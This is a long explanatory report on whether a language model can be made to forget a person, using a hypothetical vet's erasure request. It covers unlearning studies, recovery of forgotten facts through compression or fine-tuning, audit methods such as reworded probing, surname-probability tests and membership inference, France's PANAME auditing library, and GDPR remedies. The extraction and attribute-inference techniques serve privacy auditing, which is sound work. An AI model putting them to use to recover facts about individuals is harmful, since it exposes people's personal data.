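Binding rose from 65.0 to 77.5 per cent, or from 26 to 31 "yes" answers on 40 pairs. This is the study's most surprising result, because it suggests that removing facts about people can make it easier to confirm that two pieces of evidence belong to the same person. But the test contained no pairs from different people, so a general increase in "yes" answers would also raise the score.

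A general habit of saying yes seems to partly explain the result in the smallest model, with 2 billion weights, where binding rose steeply for forgotten and remembered people alike. But it cannot explain the pattern in the 8-billion-weight model, where binding fell from 52.3 to 30.2 per cent for remembered people. Five extra answers about five invented people are weak evidence for a new privacy risk, but better evidence that a low score on attributes doesn't guarantee a low score on links.

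Sun and colleagues also counted how often an attribute of a forgotten person was still available through at least one route, whether name, face or fingerprint. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and method, the figures were:

| Attribute | Still recoverable |
|---|---|
| Gender | 100.0% |
| Medication | 98.7% |
| Nationality | 82.7% |
| Date of birth | 41.3% |
| Address | 32.0% |
| ID number | 30.7% |

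The attributes that most often survive removal, such as gender and medication, are weak evidence that a model retains information about the person. The models were still exposed to the common values of these attributes in other people's profiles, so they can often produce the right answer without that information. For example, 41 of the 60 people take no medication, so "none" is usually right. A correct ID number is strong evidence because nobody else has the same one.

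Whether a model still connects a person with an attribute after removal also depends on the direction of the question. Sun and colleagues tested pairs of a person and an attribute that the model could originally connect both ways. After MMUN-Lang, the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest, still answered "What is this person's attribute?" for 17, 40 and 4 per cent of the pairs, and "Whose attribute is this?" for 67, 100 and 60 per cent. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, only the question about the person's attribute still worked.

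Kovel's original problem is similar. A user can start from the person and ask "What happened to Ana Kovel?", or start from the fact and ask "Which vet in that region was struck off?" A company that tests only the question with her name in it could wrongly conclude that the model no longer connects her to the fact, even though it still names her in answer to the other question.

Masking the name on a document made hardly any difference, because the layout and remaining details were enough to identify the person. Among the questions that the models could answer before removal, they still identified 54 per cent of the people from documents or attributes with an explicit identifier and 52 per cent from masked documents or context. This shows that details other than a name can also lead a model to what it has learned about a person. It doesn't show what replacing Kovel's name throughout a corpus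 would achieve, because these models had seen the unmasked documents in training.

Removing more people also made removal less thorough. In 16 of 20 comparisons, more information about the forgotten people remained in the model when the researchers removed five people than when they removed one. A company with thousands of removal requests should expect worse results than those from a demonstration on a single person.

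The study resembles Kovel's case only in part. The researchers taught the models every fact directly, in question-and-answer form, while a chatbot learns a local story from a few web pages. The profiles are also much tidier than real lives. The tables give scores for models that had learned about none of the 60 people, although a model trained on the other 55 would be a closer reference.

### Facts that come back

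A model can pass its tests after unlearning and then recover the old facts through an ordinary, unrelated change such as compression. Developers often use a form of compression called quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang and colleagues showed that this can bring back supposedly forgotten information. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes it as one of the easiest attacks on unlearning, since it needs no special prompts or further training.

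Compression can undo unlearning because it rounds the weights. Methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities change each weight only slightly. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and compression then rounds it to the nearest tenth, the result is 0.4, the same as if the weight had never changed. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that 8-bit weights, which are rounded more finely, gave results closer to the uncompressed model's than 4-bit weights did. Unlearning by gradient ascent appeared to survive 4-bit compression only because it had already made the model useless.

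Several 2026 methods hold up better under compression. *KUDA*'s (2026) forgetting mostly survived compression to 8 and 4 bits, although the 4-bit model was somewhat less useful. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports less recovery of forgotten knowledge, using a method that looks for weights where small changes do not matter. Developers can therefore reduce this recovery, but they have to design for compression.

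Further training can also bring back forgotten material. In *DurableUn* (2026), gradient ascent cut a model's accuracy on the forgotten material to 3 per cent. After 50 short steps of training on 200 unrelated examples, accuracy rose to 44 per cent. With two other methods, it rose to 11 and 22 per cent. The unrelated examples could not have taught the model the forgotten facts, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

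With the paper's own method, the model's accuracy on the forgotten material was 4 per cent before the extra training and zero after it. But at the same setting, its accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep was only 4.5 per cent, so the forgetting may have lasted because the method erased nearly everything.

A small experiment suggests that the length of training also matters. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned an artificial grammar, and further training then suppressed some of its rules. At first the network relearned most of the suppressed rules much faster than a new network could learn them, so it had kept a trace of them. After much longer training without the rules, that advantage disappeared. If large models behave similarly, a brief round of unlearning would hide Kovel's story, but removing it would take much longer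 training.

The danger to Kovel is greatest if the company publishes the model's weights. The company could test the model carefully, find nothing about her and release it. Another business might then compress the model to run on its own computers, and the story could reappear even though no one was looking for it.

### What "unlearning" should mean

Bogen and colleagues argue that results like these come from confusing two goals, removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data. Suppression, in their wider use of the word, makes certain outputs less likely, either by filtering them or by changing the weights. Neither guarantees the other, since a model trained without someone's phone number may still generate it from what it learned about phone numbers, and one that never outputs the number may still contain it.

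Bogen and colleagues also distinguish a model from what users do with it. A user can put facts about a person into the prompt, and the model can combine them with what it learned from similar people to infer, for example, that person's health. They doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, because any method may also change answers that nobody meant to change, but they think it can form part of a reasonable effort.

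Unlearning researchers have mostly responded by defining their terms more narrowly. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match the result of retraining without a precisely specified set of data. Refusals, filters, edits and lowered probabilities would have other names and their own tests. Under this definition, gradient ascent and NPO do not count as unlearning merely because the model stops giving an answer. EUPG does not strictly qualify, because the forgotten record still influences the model through the protected copy.

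Triantafillou, who also co-wrote the paper by Bogen and colleagues, makes a different distinction with her co-authors. They use *untraining* for removing the effect of specific examples, and *unlearning* for removing a whole concept or behaviour when the developer has only some examples of it. The target for untraining is a model trained without those specific examples, while the target for unlearning is a model trained without any examples of the concept, including ones the developer doesn't have.

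Triantafillou and colleagues classify privacy requests as untraining. That fits a customer who asks a company to delete her account records, since the company knows exactly which records those are, but it fits Kovel's case poorly because the company may miss the forum thread. They cite experiments on corrupted data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the developer had found only some of the bad examples.

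Kovel needs something closer to what they call unlearning, where the concept to remove is everything written about her and the report is one example of it. The method would have to generalise from the report to the thread without removing what the model knows about the other two reinstated vets, whose stories are much like hers.

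## How to test whether a person has been erased

Only a test can show whether a removal method worked on both the newspaper report and the forum thread, and whether it left the model's knowledge of the other two reinstated vets intact. If the chatbot company applies such a method and tells Kovel that her story is gone, she, the company or a regulator can audit that claim by questioning the model. The choices the auditor makes before asking any questions largely determine what the answers prove.

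### What to settle before the first question

The company could be making any of three claims, and different evidence would refute each.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot no longer discusses Kovel by name | A user types her name and gets the story |
| The model no longer links Kovel to the hearing | With the filter off, some question leads from her to the hearing or from the hearing to her |
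| Nothing in the model depends on her data | The model produces facts about her more often than a model trained without her data |

The original name block satisfied the first claim and would have failed the other two.

The auditor also has to decide what kind of questioner to test against. A farmer asks a few questions in the local language and already knows a good deal about the local vets. An employer abroad might have an agent ask hundreds of questions. Someone who has downloaded the weights can ask millions and read the probability the model assigns to every token. The auditor needs at least as much access as the most capable person the claim covers, so testing only the public chatbot cannot support a claim about published weights.

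Next, the auditor chooses which outside facts the questions may contain. Staufer put up to four true facts about the person in front of some test sentences, so that the model could distinguish the person from others with the same name, and cites earlier work in which extra facts made extraction easier. But a fact that is already in the question never counts as recovered, so a question that contains the whole story leaves nothing to test. For Kovel, the auditor could allow what any client knows, such as her region and type of practice, and treat everything about the hearing as an answer to look for.

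Finally, the auditor should write down what counts as a pass. Xu and colleagues want researchers to set the thresholds, and the rules for handling uncertainty, before they judge the result. If a test is missing, they consider the claim unsupported. Without such rules, a company could run a dozen tests and report only the nine it passed.

### The list of facts to look for

An auditor has to know the correct answer to recognise it. To test whether the model can still give the year of the hearing, someone therefore has to keep a record of that year.

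The company can compile the list from the documents it removed, but any mistakes in the removal then carry over to the audit. If the company missed the forum thread, its list lacks every detail that appears only there. Kovel could fill the gaps, but she would have to tell the company things about herself that it may not have known. She might reasonably prefer to tell an independent auditor instead.

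The finished list is sensitive because it puts on one page everything Kovel wants forgotten. Replacing each answer with a hash, a code that can't be directly reversed, protects it very little. The hearing took place in one of perhaps 40 years, so anyone with the file could compute the hash for each year and see which one matches. The company will also want to keep the list to test later versions of the model, which is awkward when the request was to erase the facts on it. Kovel or the independent auditor could keep the list instead.

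The questions also contain some of these facts, which end up in the chat logs and perhaps in later training data if the auditor types the questions into the public chatbot. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for organisations to try out the French regulator's audit software, warns that extraction tests can count as processing personal data. It requires participants to document a legal basis and put appropriate safeguards in place, such as working in a secure environment, limiting access and keeping a record of what they do.

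### The questions

A reasonable set of tests for Kovel would look like this:

| Test | Example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| From name to fact | "Has Ana Kovel ever lost her licence?" | The model may still name her when someone asks about the hearing |
| From fact to name | "Which vet in that region was struck off?" | The model may tell the story without the name |
| Description without a name | "What happened to the woman in that region who runs a horse practice?" | A neighbour may know a detail that no tester used |
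| Indirect wording and other languages | "Should I worry about any of the vets there?" | Another wording may work |
| Membership inference | Measure how predictable the model finds the newspaper report | The model may have learned the story from another document |
| Comparison with a reference model | Put all the questions to a model trained without her data | Both models may give the same answer because of a document that the company missed |

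The auditor should also ask the model about the other reinstated vets and the board's procedures, because a model that has lost that information too would still pass every test in the table.

Good results on several kinds of test do not predict the result on another, so an auditor who stops early can wrongly report a complete success. Sun and colleagues used the method R2MU to make a model with 2 billion weights forget five people it had learned about. The model then answered 16.2 per cent of questions about their attributes correctly, against 15.2 per cent before it learned about them. Its scores for identifying them and for matching two pieces of evidence were also the same as before it learned about them. But on questions that combined several clues, it scored 60.0 per cent, against 27.8 per cent before it learned about them.

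Test results can also depend on wording. Staufer had one model write 50 rewordings of each test sentence and another rank them, then kept the ten that best kept the meaning while changing the phrasing. He also cites evidence that small changes in style, or translation into another language, can change what a model reveals. Kovel's newspaper was not in English, so the auditor should test in the local language first.

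The scoring rule can also change the result. Sun and colleagues counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. Under that rule, a chatbot's list of all 12 vets in the region would count as identifying Kovel. A rule that accepts only an exact match would wrongly reject "the year after the big flood" as an answer to when the hearing took place. When testing for a single person, the auditor can read all the responses instead of relying on a rule.

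### Refusals and web search

If the chatbot answers "I can't discuss private individuals", the information about Kovel may be gone from the model, or the chatbot may be withholding it. Turning off the filter doesn't always settle which, because training can make the model itself refuse. An auditor with access to token probabilities can avoid this problem by giving the model the unfinished sentence "The vet in that region who was struck off is called Ana" and comparing the probability of "Kovel" with the probabilities of 100 other surnames. Staufer notes that an outsider can sometimes reconstruct these probabilities, if the company's interface reveals enough about the model's most likely next tokens.

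If "Kovel" comes first among the 101 surnames, the model has probably retained the link. If it comes last, the company may merely have suppressed the name. Either result can happen by chance, so the auditor should repeat the comparison with other sentences.

The auditor should ask every question with web search off and again with it on. If the story appears only with search on, it probably comes from the newspaper's website. The auditor should also read the model's search queries. If a name appears in a query before it has appeared in any result, as in Wen and Li's experiments, it probably came from the weights. Last, the auditor should run the questions with both the filter and search on, because that is what ordinary users get.

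Even with search switched off, a chatbot can still draw on any memory of earlier conversations or stored copy of web pages it has, so its answers may not come from the weights alone. Xu and colleagues point out that these sources can bring information back after an update to the model. They also say that another company's confirmation that it has deleted its copy does not verify the deletion.

### Telling a retained fact from a guess

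A reference model gives the best estimate of how often the company's model would be right by guessing. The CNIL asked its volunteers whether they could supply reference models and, if not, whether the main obstacle was computing power, code or software. For a large language model, the main obstacle is nearly always computing power.

Without a reference model, the auditor can ask the same questions about invented people. If the model says that an invented vet called Ina Koval was struck off as often as it says so about Ana Kovel, the exact name makes no difference to the answer. But the invented vet must not work in Kovel's region, because the region and profession may be enough for the model to recall the real story and apply it to Koval too. The auditor would then see equal scores and wrongly conclude that the model was guessing about both.

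Real vets who do not appear in the corpus make a more realistic comparison because the auditor did not make up their names and careers. However, confirming that they are absent is as difficult as finding every document about Kovel. The auditor also has to collect facts about people who never asked to take part.

Neither substitute shows what a model would output about Kovel herself if it had learned only about her region. For example, a model might guess a detail about Kovel from the horse breeding in her region, and comparing her with an invented vet from a dairy region could make that guess look like a retained fact.

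Artificial text can serve a similar purpose in membership inference. *PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) uses generated data as the examples that were not in the training set, and requires no retraining and only part of the training data. An auditor could generate reports of hearings that never happened and compare the model's response to them with its response to the report on Kovel. The auditor would have to check that the model was not just reacting to differences between generated text and a journalist's writing.

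### How reliable membership inference is

Most membership inference methods rely on a model assigning higher probability to text from its training corpus than to similar text it was not trained on. Researchers usually summarise a method's accuracy as the AUC, which is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a random text from the corpus than to a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

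In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They matched texts from inside and outside the corpus for vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date. The best methods reached an AUC of 0.68, and the 15 methods that need no labelled examples averaged 0.58. One of the two best methods, also one of the simplest, compares how predictable a text is to the model with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

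The two methods that prompt the model both scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Kovel can only type questions into the chatbot, so she could not use membership inference to check the company's claim. Results also varied with the kind of text: the more effective methods averaged an AUC of 0.90 on one set of specially prepared maths exercises but only 0.62 on ordinary web pages, even though a typical page in the test had appeared in the corpus about nine times.

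Some earlier studies reported much better results, often because they compared old texts from the corpus with newer texts from outside it. A method can then score well by recognising a text's age. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching their texts, the AUC of individual methods changed by up to 0.42. On one collection of maths web pages, the AUC rose by 0.29 for one method and fell by 0.31 for another. An auditor who compared the old report about Kovel with this year's local news could therefore get a score that is too high or too low.

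A stronger method called LiRA has also had limited success. Unlike the methods above, it trains reference models from scratch, which takes much more computation. It trains many of them on random halves of a large collection of texts, so that some have processed a given text and others have not, and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and generally used 128 reference models per attack. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7. It rose to about 0.8 when they trained a model on the same data ten times.

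An average of 0.7 doesn't reflect how unstable the result for a single text can be, and Kovel's case may depend on a single text. Hayes and colleagues found that for many texts the result could change with the random seed, which sets the order of the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be in the training set, 713 were in it, compared with about 500 expected from random picks.

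None of those 713 texts was practical to extract. Even the easiest would take about 230,000 prompts for a 90 per cent chance of getting the next 50 tokens word for word. A model can therefore show traces of a text that it will practically never recite. The experiment did not test whether the models could give the same facts in other words, which matters more to Kovel.

Methods can do better on models that a company has trained further on a small dataset, but the AUC still makes them look better than they are. In one set of results in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the best method had an AUC of 0.72, but it detected only 5.3 per cent of the training texts when the threshold allowed 1 false alarm per 100 texts from outside the training data.

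Suppose an auditor applies that threshold and starts out thinking it equally likely that the model has or has not learned from the report about Kovel. If the method raises an alarm, the probability that it has rises to

> 0.053 / (0.053 + 0.01) ≈ 84%

If there is no alarm, it falls only to

> 0.947 / (0.947 + 0.99) ≈ 49%

An alarm would be fairly strong evidence against the company. Kovel would learn almost nothing from the absence of an alarm, but the company would present it as proof of erasure.

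The company can search its own files to find out whether the report was in the original corpus, so it doesn't need membership inference for that. After removal, membership inference might show whether the model still has signs of having been trained on the report. But those signs would also appear if the company had missed the forum thread and the thread quoted the report at length. Shi and colleagues avoided this confusion by excluding outside texts that shared a fifth or more of their 13-token sequences with the corpus.

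### Fourteen correct answers in 200

Questions about facts are a more direct test of what Kovel wants to know. Suppose the auditor puts 200 prompts to the company's model and to a reference model. The company's model gives a correct fact about Kovel 14 times (7 per cent) and the reference model 4 times (2 per cent). Together that is 18 correct answers in 400, or 4.5 per cent. The standard test divides the gap between the two rates by the typical gap that chance would produce if both models had the same true rate:

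> z = (0.07 − 0.02) / √(0.045 × 0.955 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.4

A gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 1.6 per cent of the time. Most researchers would call that statistically significant and conclude that the model still depends on Kovel's data.

Now suppose the company's model gives no correct answers at all. Its true success rate could still be above zero. The highest rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with 200 failures is the one at which they would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

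> (1 − *p*)^200 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1.5%

At that rate, someone who asked 154 questions of the same kind, which an agent could do in minutes, would have a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one correct answer.

### Rewording a question is not a new trial

Both calculations treat the 200 prompts as independent, like coin tosses. But an auditor would more likely write 20 questions about Kovel and reword each into ten versions. The ten results for a question then contain little more information than one. If the model has retained the year of the hearing, for example, several versions will probably bring it out; otherwise, all ten will probably fail.

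Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with the design effect,

> 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of versions of each question and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two versions. Dividing 200 by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. Dividing z by its square root corrects the comparison between the models.

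| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent prompts | z for 14 against 4 | Upper limit after no correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2.41 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 105 | 1.75 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 1.03 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.76 | 13.9% |

A correlation of 0.1 is enough to bring z below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. In Staufer's tests, models often revealed a fact under some wordings but not others, so the correlation is probably well below 1, but that is no reason to assume it is zero. When every answer is wrong, the auditor cannot estimate the correlation from the results and has to use an estimate from tests on other people.

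Giving both models the same prompts has the opposite effect. If the company's model answered 14 prompts correctly, including all four that the reference model answered correctly, the models differ on only ten prompts, and only the company's model answered those correctly. A test for paired results then gives 10/√10, or about 3.2, before any correction for rewording. The auditor should therefore record which prompts each model answered correctly, as well as how many.

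An average over 20 questions can also hide the answer Kovel cares about. If ten of the 14 correct answers were to the ten versions of the question about the year, the evidence that the model retains her facts in general would be weak, but the model might still have retained the year.

Ten matching answers do not prove that either, because a model that guesses a year may repeat the guess in every version. If a guess has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, ten identical guesses have the same 1 in 20 chance. With 20 questions of that difficulty, the chance of at least one lucky guess is

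> 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The auditor should follow up by asking for details that a lucky guess would not supply, such as the month of the hearing or the board's reasons. The auditor learns far more from asking about different details than from rewording the same question.

### PANAME and other tools from the French regulator

Few companies have staff who can run all these tests. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), a launch announcement, lists the obstacles: the research is scattered, its code often needs a lot of work before a company can use it, and there is no common standard. PANAME, short for Privacy Auditing of AI Models, is a software library meant to remove these obstacles. The CNIL leads the project and provides the legal framework, while PEReN, a government unit for digital regulation, writes most of the software. France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI and a research project led by the computer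 science institute Inria contribute expertise.

Lausson (2026) reports in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that the partners published the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026. About thirty volunteer companies tried it beforehand, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The library connects to the model, prepares the data, runs the attacks, calculates the risk and writes a report. It offers membership inference, reconstruction of training data and attribute inference, and works either through a model's ordinary interface or with access to its internals.

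Attribute inference comes closest to what Kovel needs. In the CNIL's example, an attacker knows someone's age, sex and postcode but not their income. The attacker tries different incomes and notes which makes the model most confident. This is much like comparing "Kovel" with 100 other surnames. The auditor again needs a baseline to tell whether the model's confidence comes from that person's own data or from a guess based on the postcode.

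The library, however, helps developers show whether a model as a whole is anonymous under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, not whether it retains anything about Kovel. A model could pass because the test data did not include her, and the partners caution that a negative result cannot rule out leakage. To audit her erasure request, the company would have to supply its own list of facts and its own questions about the hearing.

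During the trial, the CNIL also told participants not to base any decision about an individual on the results. This condition applied because the trial was legally treated as scientific research. A company that wants to use such tests to decide on Kovel's request needs another legal basis for them.

An audit also covers only the version of the model that the auditor tested. If the company has published the model's weights, others may have compressed the model or trained it further, and either change can bring a suppressed fact back. Another French tool, Genmod, can help find these copies. The CNIL's *AI* (2026), an announcement from August, describes it as a demonstrator for exploring the family tree of models with public weights, and the new version updates its data automatically. The company could use Genmod to choose which descendants of its model to question about Kovel. A copy that a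 business runs privately on its own computers might not appear in the tool.

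## What the law can require when full removal is impractical

Suppose an audit shows that the company's model still connects Kovel to the hearing. The company replies that no method can reliably remove one person from a model of this size, and that retraining it would cost €40 million. Kovel complains to her national data protection authority, which has to decide what to order.

Under Article 58(2) of the GDPR, the authority can order a company to grant a person's request, change how it processes data by a set date, erase data, or stop processing altogether. Any order must be proportionate, so the authority has to weigh each measure's benefit to Kovel against the burden on the company and the chatbot's other users.

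### Five possible orders

| Order | Main legal basis | Effect on Kovel's story |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress outputs | Articles 18, 21 and 25 | The chatbot stops telling it, but the weights stay the same |
| Remove her documents from the corpus | Article 17 | The next model cannot learn it from those documents, but the current model is unchanged |
| Unlearn | Article 17, applied to the weights | The current model reveals less, but the story may come back |
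| Retrain | Article 17, applied to the weights | A new model replaces the old one and knows only what the company failed to find |
| Withdraw the model | Article 58(2)(f) and (g) | The company's model can no longer tell it to anyone, but downloaded copies can |

Suppression, which means blocking the chatbot from telling the story, works fastest. Article 18 lets Kovel demand that the company restrict its use of her data while the two sides argue over whose interests prevail, and suppression is the closest a chatbot can come to that. But a temporary block can easily become permanent, because once the chatbot stops telling the story, Kovel can no longer see what the weights retain and the company has little reason to spend more money on her case.

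Italy's data protection authority accepted a compromise of this sort in 2023. It temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. The service resumed after OpenAI made changes that included giving people a way to object to the use of their data for training and to have inaccurate information erased. OpenAI said it was technically unable to correct such information.

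An order to remove data from the corpus is the easiest to justify, because nobody disputes that a text file about Kovel contains personal data. The company must also stop its crawler from downloading the newspaper report again, so it has to keep a record of what to skip. Regulators have often acted on the data itself. In 2022 the CNIL fined Clearview AI, which had built a face search engine from scraped photographs, €20 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in France. In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took the social network X to court, and X undertook to stop using certain posts by European users to train its chatbot, Grok.

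Unlearning changes the current model and costs far less than retraining, but its results are uncertain. Grasshoff and colleagues also describe a legal problem. A model can deteriorate quickly as the developer removes more data, and it may deteriorate more for some groups of people than for others. That could conflict with the GDPR's own principles of accuracy and fairness, and with the accuracy that the EU's AI Act requires of high-risk systems. Nobody has settled how much damage to a model would excuse a company from unlearning.

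Lawyers disagree most about retraining. As Grasshoff and colleagues report, Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argued in 2023 that a person can demand full retraining under Article 17 because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. But training in shards also gives a guarantee if the developer planned for it. The CNIL considers retraining so expensive that a company may in principle reject the request. The strength of that argument depends on when the retraining would happen. A special run for Kovel would cost €40 million for one person. If 20,000 people were waiting, the same run would cost €2,000 per person. If the company already plans to train a new model next year, it would only need to find her documents to leave her out.

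The most severe order an authority can give is to erase the model itself. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB accepted that an authority may order this for an unlawfully trained model if erasing part of the dataset is not possible and the order is proportionate. The authority may consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models several times. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo app that had misled its users about face recognition, had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with their pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. The FTC reasons that a company should not keep the benefit of data it obtained unlawfully.

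Those companies had built narrow models from their own customers' data, and the unlawful data were central to those models. Kovel's documents are a few among billions, and destroying a chatbot that millions of people use would be disproportionate to her complaint. Withdrawing the chatbot becomes plausible only if the company had no right to scrape most of its corpus, and that case would mostly concern other people's data.

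### Whether cost excuses the company

Article 17(1) requires erasure "without undue delay" and has no exception for cost. Several neighbouring provisions do allow for effort:

| Provision | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Articles 11 and 12(2) | Refusal if the controller shows that it cannot identify the person in its data |
| Article 12(3) | One month to report what it has done, plus two more for complex or numerous requests |
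| Article 12(5) | Refusal or a fee if a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive |
| Article 17(2) | Only reasonable steps to inform other controllers, given the technology and the cost |
| Article 19 | No notice to recipients if that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| Article 21(1) | Continued processing on compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests |
| Article 25(1) | Design measures that take account of cost, the state of the art and the risks |

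Kovel's best argument is that legislators wrote cost into Articles 17(2) and 25 of the GDPR but left it out of Article 17(1). The company can answer that data protection is not an absolute right. Recital 4 requires it to be balanced against other rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, and Grasshoff and colleagues note that the CNIL also relies on that freedom.

Both arguments have some force. Proportionality can determine which method the company must use and how soon. It is much harder to see how it could cancel the duty, because then the companies with the largest and least manageable models would owe people the least. Cost also fits poorly into Article 21, which requires the company to have compelling grounds for the processing itself, and the expense of stopping is not a reason to have started.

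Article 25 also weakens the company's claim that full removal is impractical, because it applies when a company chooses its methods as well as when it uses them. The company could have indexed its sources, removed repeated passages or trained in shards, so it cannot fairly object to a cost that a reasonable design would have avoided. This argument is stronger against a large developer that has known about erasure requests for years than against a small business that runs a model somebody else trained.

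The exception for controllers that cannot identify the person may be the widest. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, the CNIL's guidance suggests that a controller generally cannot identify a particular person within a model today, and may be able to refuse a request by showing this. They warn that a broad reading would create "a dangerous loophole". They also suggest that searching a model for one person could conflict with Article 11, since the search is itself processing and may expose other people's data.

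Under Article 11, a company doesn't have to collect extra information just to identify someone, but the person can supply it herself. The exception then stops applying to the extent that her information makes identification possible. Kovel can give the company the question about the struck-off vet and the chatbot's answer. The company would then struggle to argue that it can't find her in the model.

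Within a month, or three at most, the company has to tell Kovel what it has done, but it may not have to finish removing her from the weights by then. It could report that it has blocked the story, deleted the files and scheduled her removal from the weights for the next training run. Whether waiting for that run is "undue delay" depends on how long she waits and how well the block works in the meantime. A six-month wait with an effective filter might be acceptable, but an open-ended promise to remove her would not be.

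### Delisting and the name block

The company has a better defence in the case law on search engines than in an argument about cost. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man complained that a search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay social security debts. Spain's data protection authority let the newspaper keep the notices, but the Court of Justice held that Google could be required to remove the links from the results for his name, because a search by name gives anyone a structured profile of a person.

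This remedy, called delisting, is a form of suppression, because Google keeps the page in its index and still shows it for searches that don't use the person's name. But the court has since treated delisting as an application of Article 17. The chatbot's developer can therefore argue that if Google satisfies the right to erasure by hiding a page from searches for a name, a chatbot should satisfy it by blocking "Ana Kovel".

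The argument works for outputs, but it doesn't easily extend to the weights. Google has a reason to keep the page in its index, since someone researching forced sales in the 1990s may need it, and the index only points to what the newspaper publishes. The chatbot company would need a comparable reason for its model to retain Kovel's story. A general need for information about disciplinary cases would not be enough, because the model can provide that information without retaining hers.

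The comparison also doesn't address Kovel's main problem. *Google Spain* concerned searches for a person's name, but the question "which vet in that region was struck off?" identifies her without naming her. A court could therefore extend delisting to descriptions that fit only one person, though that would go beyond the ruling in *Google Spain*.

Delisting also requires weighing the person's rights against the public's right to information. Politicians' requests usually fail and private people's usually succeed, and Kovel is somewhere in between. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities wrote in their guidelines on *Google Spain* that members of regulated professions usually play a role in public life. Farmers have a real interest in knowing about their vet's past misconduct. But Kovel's hearing was years ago, and the board has since judged her fit to practise.

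*GC and Others* (2019) suggests what the law could still require if the balance goes against Kovel. The case concerned links to reports of criminal proceedings, and the court listed the factors to weigh: the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time that has passed, the person's public role and the consequences for them. It added that even where a link may stay, the search engine must arrange its results so that the overall picture reflects the person's current legal position. A disciplinary hearing is not a criminal trial, but the reasoning fits Kovel's case well. A chatbot gives one answer instead of a ranked list, so the equivalent would be to include the reinstatement whenever it mentions the striking-off.

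Filters and unlearning also differ in geographic reach. In a separate judgment on the same day, the court held that EU law does not require Google to delist worldwide. A company can switch on a filter for European users only, which would leave Kovel exposed to an employer elsewhere. Unlearning changes the weights, so it affects everyone who uses that model. It therefore protects people more, but it is also easier to criticize for imposing one region's balance between privacy and free speech on other regions.

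### When the chatbot searches the web

Even a perfectly retrained model can repeat Kovel's story if its search tool fetches the newspaper's page. In that case, the company chooses pages in response to a question and shows users what they contain, much as a search engine does, so delisting is a natural remedy.

Relying on a search engine that has already delisted the page may not be enough. Suppose a user asks the chatbot about Ana Kovel. The chatbot searches for her name and finds only her practice. It then searches for "vet disciplinary hearing" and the name of the region. The delisting does not apply to that search, so the chatbot finds the report and includes the story in its answer. A person could do the same, but few would think of it, while AI agents routinely reword their searches.

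To prevent this, the company has to apply the delisting to the user's question instead of to each search. If the user asked about Kovel, the answer should leave out the report, however the tool found it. She has no clear right under current law to have the report left out when the question was about the hearing.

She could also go back to the newspaper and ask it to remove her name. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights upheld an order requiring a newspaper to anonymise the online archive copy of an old article about a fatal road accident. The driver had served his sentence and obtained legal rehabilitation. A newspaper's right to keep an article therefore does not always include the right to keep a name in it, although courts remain cautious about altering archives. Removing her name from the article would protect her from agents more than anything the chatbot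 company can do, because strangers find the name on that page.

### A false murder conviction

The company in Kovel's case learned something true from a real document. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Meyerdierks and Jansen, 2026) discusses a case in which the information was false. ChatGPT told a user that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. It had made up the crime, but the answer included the man's full name and details that resembled his real life.

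The privacy campaign group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. The group alleged a breach of the GDPR's accuracy principle and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to stop producing such results. The case has since moved to Ireland's DPC, which was still handling it in October 2026.

Meyerdierks and Jansen argue that whether a false statement of this kind is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. This is a sensible distinction. If a user requests a crime novel with a real person as the murderer, readers know the story is fiction, but a neighbour who reads an answer to "who is this man?" will treat it as information about him.

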